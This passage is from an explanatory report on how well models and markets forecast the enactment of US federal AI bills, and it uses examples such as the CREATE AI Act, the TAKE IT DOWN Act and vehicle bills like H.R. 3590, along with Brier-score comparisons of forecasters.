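The published model's odds would also have been slow to reflect the CREATE AI Act's main success, its approval in committee. They could reflect progress mainly through a new official text, and LegiScan still listed the introduced version of H.R. 2385 as the latest in September 2026, more than two months after the 29–0 committee vote. The 2023 Senate bill would normally have received a new text when its committee reported it in December 2024. Its odds would then probably have risen, but only 17 days before the Congress ended.

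## Which AI measures became law, and what does that say about the odds?

A few AI bills have become law under their own numbers, and others have been enacted as part of a much larger bill. The table shows six of the best-known examples since 2020. No Skopos Labs score has been found for any of them.

| Measure | Main effect | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| **Under its own number** | | |
| IOGAN Act, S. 2904 | Supports research on detecting AI-generated fakes | December 23, 2020 |
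| AI Training Act, S. 2551 | Trains federal purchasing staff in AI | October 17, 2022 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, S. 146 | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | May 19, 2025 |
| **Inside another bill** | | |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | Sets up a center to help agencies use AI | December 27, 2020, in a spending law, H.R. 133 |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Coordinates federal AI research | January 1, 2021, in the annual defense act, H.R. 6395 |
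| Advancing American AI Act | Makes agencies list their uses of AI | December 23, 2022, in the annual defense act, H.R. 7776 |

The three bills that passed on their own were narrow, and each had sponsors from both parties. Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act puts duties on private companies. It requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide to selected AI bills. As of August 3, 2026, the act was the only enacted law in the guide.

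Some of the AI bills that became law had features associated with enactment. Gary Peters, who sponsored the AI Training Act, and Ted Cruz, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, each chaired the Senate committee that handled his bill, which improved a bill's odds under GovTrack's 2012 method. But Catherine Cortez Masto, who sponsored the IOGAN Act, was a Democrat in a Republican Senate, which would have lowered her bill's odds in Nay's model.

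The TAKE IT DOWN Act also needed a second try. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended a month later. A low score for that version would have matched the outcome, even though the same policy was law by May 2025.

Two more recent laws deal with AI only in part. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, allows limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other advanced technology. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that the president signed H.R. 2347, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on December 3, 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) describes it as a permitting law. One provision makes eligible AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines pay all the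 electricity transmission costs assigned to them.

### When the bill dies but the policy becomes law

A forecast that a bill will fail can be right even if its policy becomes law through another bill. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced the National AI Initiative Act as H.R. 6216 in March 2020. A version of it became law as part of the defense act on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode the president's veto. H.R. 6216 died two days later, when that Congress ended.

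Suppose a model had given H.R. 6216 a 3 percent chance of enactment. Nay's test would have counted the bill as a failure and given the low forecast a good score. But a university deciding whether to prepare for a national AI research program would have been badly misled if it had taken 3 percent as the program's chances.

A policy can be much more likely to become law than a standalone bill proposing it. Suppose a policy has a House bill and a Senate companion, each with a 2 percent chance of enactment, and also has a 10 percent chance of passing inside a defense or spending bill. If only one of these can happen, the policy has a 14 percent chance of becoming law, while each bill's page would show 2 percent.

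Steptoe's guide shows how hard it is to follow a policy by its bill number. In August 2026, it still listed the FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese technology, as "Introduced," eight months after the defense act had dealt with the same subject. It also listed the SAFE BOTs Act, on chatbots and children, as introduced, although the House had passed the KIDS Act, a larger package that contained it, on June 29.

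Congress also reuses bill numbers. S. 2714 was the CREATE AI Act in the 118th Congress and is a chatbot bill in the 119th, so a score for "S. 2714" is ambiguous without the Congress number.

Congress now has another chance to incorporate AI measures, in the defense bill for fiscal 2027. By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to add stricter export controls on AI chips to the final version. A similar attempt failed a year earlier. The Senate's fiscal 2026 defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators dropped it from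 the final text.

### When the number survives but the text changes

A bill can also become law with contents that have little to do with what its sponsor introduced. The best-known case is H.R. 3590, which became the Affordable Care Act. The House passed it as a housing tax bill in 2009, by a vote of 416 to 0. The Senate then replaced the text with its health care plan, which was 906 pages long when it became law. The Senate also replaced the text of the House's own health care bill, H.R. 3962, which became a law on Medicare payments and pension relief in June 2010.

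Nay's model gave H.R. 3590 a 23 percent chance of enactment at introduction, when it was still a housing bill whose sponsor chaired the House's tax committee. That figure is therefore no evidence that the model predicted health care reform. The model gave the latest version, which contained the health care text, a 60 percent chance. This looks low, since anyone following the votes shortly before enactment would have put the odds much higher.

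Nay's second example, from 2016, is H.R. 34, which started as a bill of about 30 pages on tsunami warnings and ended as the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act, a law on medical research and drug approval.

Congress does this because a bill that has already passed one chamber can carry new text through the remaining steps faster than a new bill could. Several AI measures became law this way:

- H.R. 133, which carried the AI in Government Act, began as a bill to promote educational exchanges with Mexico.
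- H.R. 7776, which carried the Advancing American AI Act, began as a bill on ports, waterways and flood control.
- S. 1071, which became the defense act for fiscal 2026, began as a bill to move one man's remains out of a national cemetery in Texas.

H.R. 2347 may be another example. The House numbers bills roughly in order of introduction, and the CREATE AI Act became H.R. 2385 on March 26, 2025, so H.R. 2347 was probably introduced that same month. Its title contains the year 2026, so Congress must at least have renamed it, and may have replaced its text.

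No model could have identified these AI laws from the bills' original texts. Someone looking up AI bills on GovTrack in 2019 would have had no reason to open the page for a bill on exchanges with Mexico. A forecast based on a bill's latest version could have included the new text, but only after Congress published it, which for H.R. 7776 was the same month the bill became law.

### How little a run of failures proves

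Six versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act have died since 2019. If GovTrack had given each a 3 percent chance of enactment, their failure would be weak evidence that the scores were accurate. Six independent bills would all fail 83 percent of the time if each had a 3 percent chance (0.97⁶), and 53 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance. Six failures are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at 3 percent as at 10 percent.

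Even that overstates the evidence, because the six bills were three pairs of companion bills. Both bills in a pair face the same president and the same opponents, and normally only one of them can become law. If each pair counts as a single attempt, the chance that all three fail is 91 percent if each has a 3 percent chance of enactment, and 73 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. The evidence then favors the 3 percent estimate by 1.25 to 1. The three attempts were not fully independent either, since the same sponsors reintroduced much the same proposal each time.

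It would take about 40 independent failures in a row to favor a forecast of 3 percent over one of 10 percent by 20 to 1. One bill becoming law is much stronger evidence than one failure. It would favor the 10 percent forecast by 3.3 to 1, enough to outweigh all six failures.

The same problem affects the overall scores. Suppose Congress considers 100 bills and enacts one. The table compares five sets of forecasts using the Brier score and log loss, where lower is better for both.

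| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% for every bill | 0.0103 | 0.065 |
| 1% for every bill | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0% for every bill | 0.0100 | Infinite |
| 50% for the winner, 1% for the rest | 0.0026 | 0.017 |
| 50% for one of the losers, 1% for the rest | 0.0124 | 0.063 |

In the first row, the enacted bill adds 0.9409 (0.97 squared) and each of the other 99 adds 0.0009, for a total of 1.03, or 0.0103 per bill. Predicting zero for every bill gives a slightly better Brier score but an infinite log loss, because it assigns zero probability to a bill that was enacted.

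The first three Brier scores in the table are nearly the same. The score improves substantially only when the forecaster identifies the bill that passed, and it is worst when the forecaster confidently picks the wrong one. A useful test of the Skopos Labs scores on AI legislation would therefore need to include the bills that passed and check whether their early scores were clearly higher than those of the many AI bills that died. The best candidates are the IOGAN Act, introduced in November 2019, and the AI Training Act, introduced in July 2021, because GovTrack may still have been showing scores then.

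### What other forecasters expected

Other forecasts of AI legislation each cover a different question. Steptoe rated individual AI bills in the 118th Congress in words instead of percentages. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* and Metaculus's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* both combine estimates from a crowd of forecasters. On Polymarket, people bet on events, and the price of a "yes" share serves as a rough probability. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* both give prices from Polymarket's market on an AI safety bill.

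| Forecaster | What it forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steptoe | Enactment of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 | "Not Likely" | Died without a committee vote |
| Steptoe | Enactment of the CREATE AI Act of 2023 | "Possible movement" | Passed committee in both chambers, then died |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A federal law that substantively regulates AI before 2026 | 1% when the question closed | Did not happen |
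| Polymarket | A federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 13% on May 30, 2026; 9% around June 3 | Runs to December 31 |
| Metaculus | A federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | 21% in mid-2026 | Runs to December 31 |

Steptoe's ratings fit what happened to the two acts. They are undated, but the newest bill on the lists is from March 2024, so Steptoe probably made them before either committee approved the CREATE AI Act that summer and fall. But the categories were broad. Steptoe's list of bills with companions and its list of Senate bills together cover 29 bills, and it rated 21 of them "Possible movement." Six were "Not Likely," one had no rating, and the REAL Political Advertisements Act was rated differently in two versions of the list. Steptoe rated none of the 29 as likely to pass, and none appears to have become law under its own number.

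"Possible movement" is also an odd rating for a column headed "Likelihood of Enactment." A bill can advance a long way and still not become law, as the CREATE AI Act did, so it is unclear whether that rating turned out right or wrong. The ratings cannot be given a Brier score because they have no percentages.

The RAND question counted only laws that explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Research funding did not qualify, so the CREATE AI Act would not have counted, and the initiative said that the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not directly regulate AI systems either. The Algorithmic Accountability Act probably would have counted. If so, the crowd's 1 percent forecast implied at most a 1 percent chance for that act, since its passage alone would have been enough for the question to resolve as yes. But 1 percent was the crowd's last forecast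 before the question closed, when Congress had little time left to act, so the crowd deserves only modest credit for being right.

According to Miller, a law would count for Polymarket's question if it banned the creation or release of certain models, limited training, restricted uses of AI or required human oversight. The market opened in November 2025 and had attracted only about $99,000 in bets by the end of May, so a few traders could have moved the price, and its fall from 13 to 9 percent within days may mean little. An earlier Polymarket question on an AI safety bill in 2025 resolved to "no," according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*.

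The 9 percent price dates from June, six months ago. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. With less than a month left in the year, the market's price is probably lower now, unless traders expect the defense bill to include a provision that counts.

Metaculus's 21 percent is more than twice Polymarket's 9 percent, but the two forecasts may be consistent. The president can issue an executive order without Congress, so the Metaculus question can resolve "yes" more easily.
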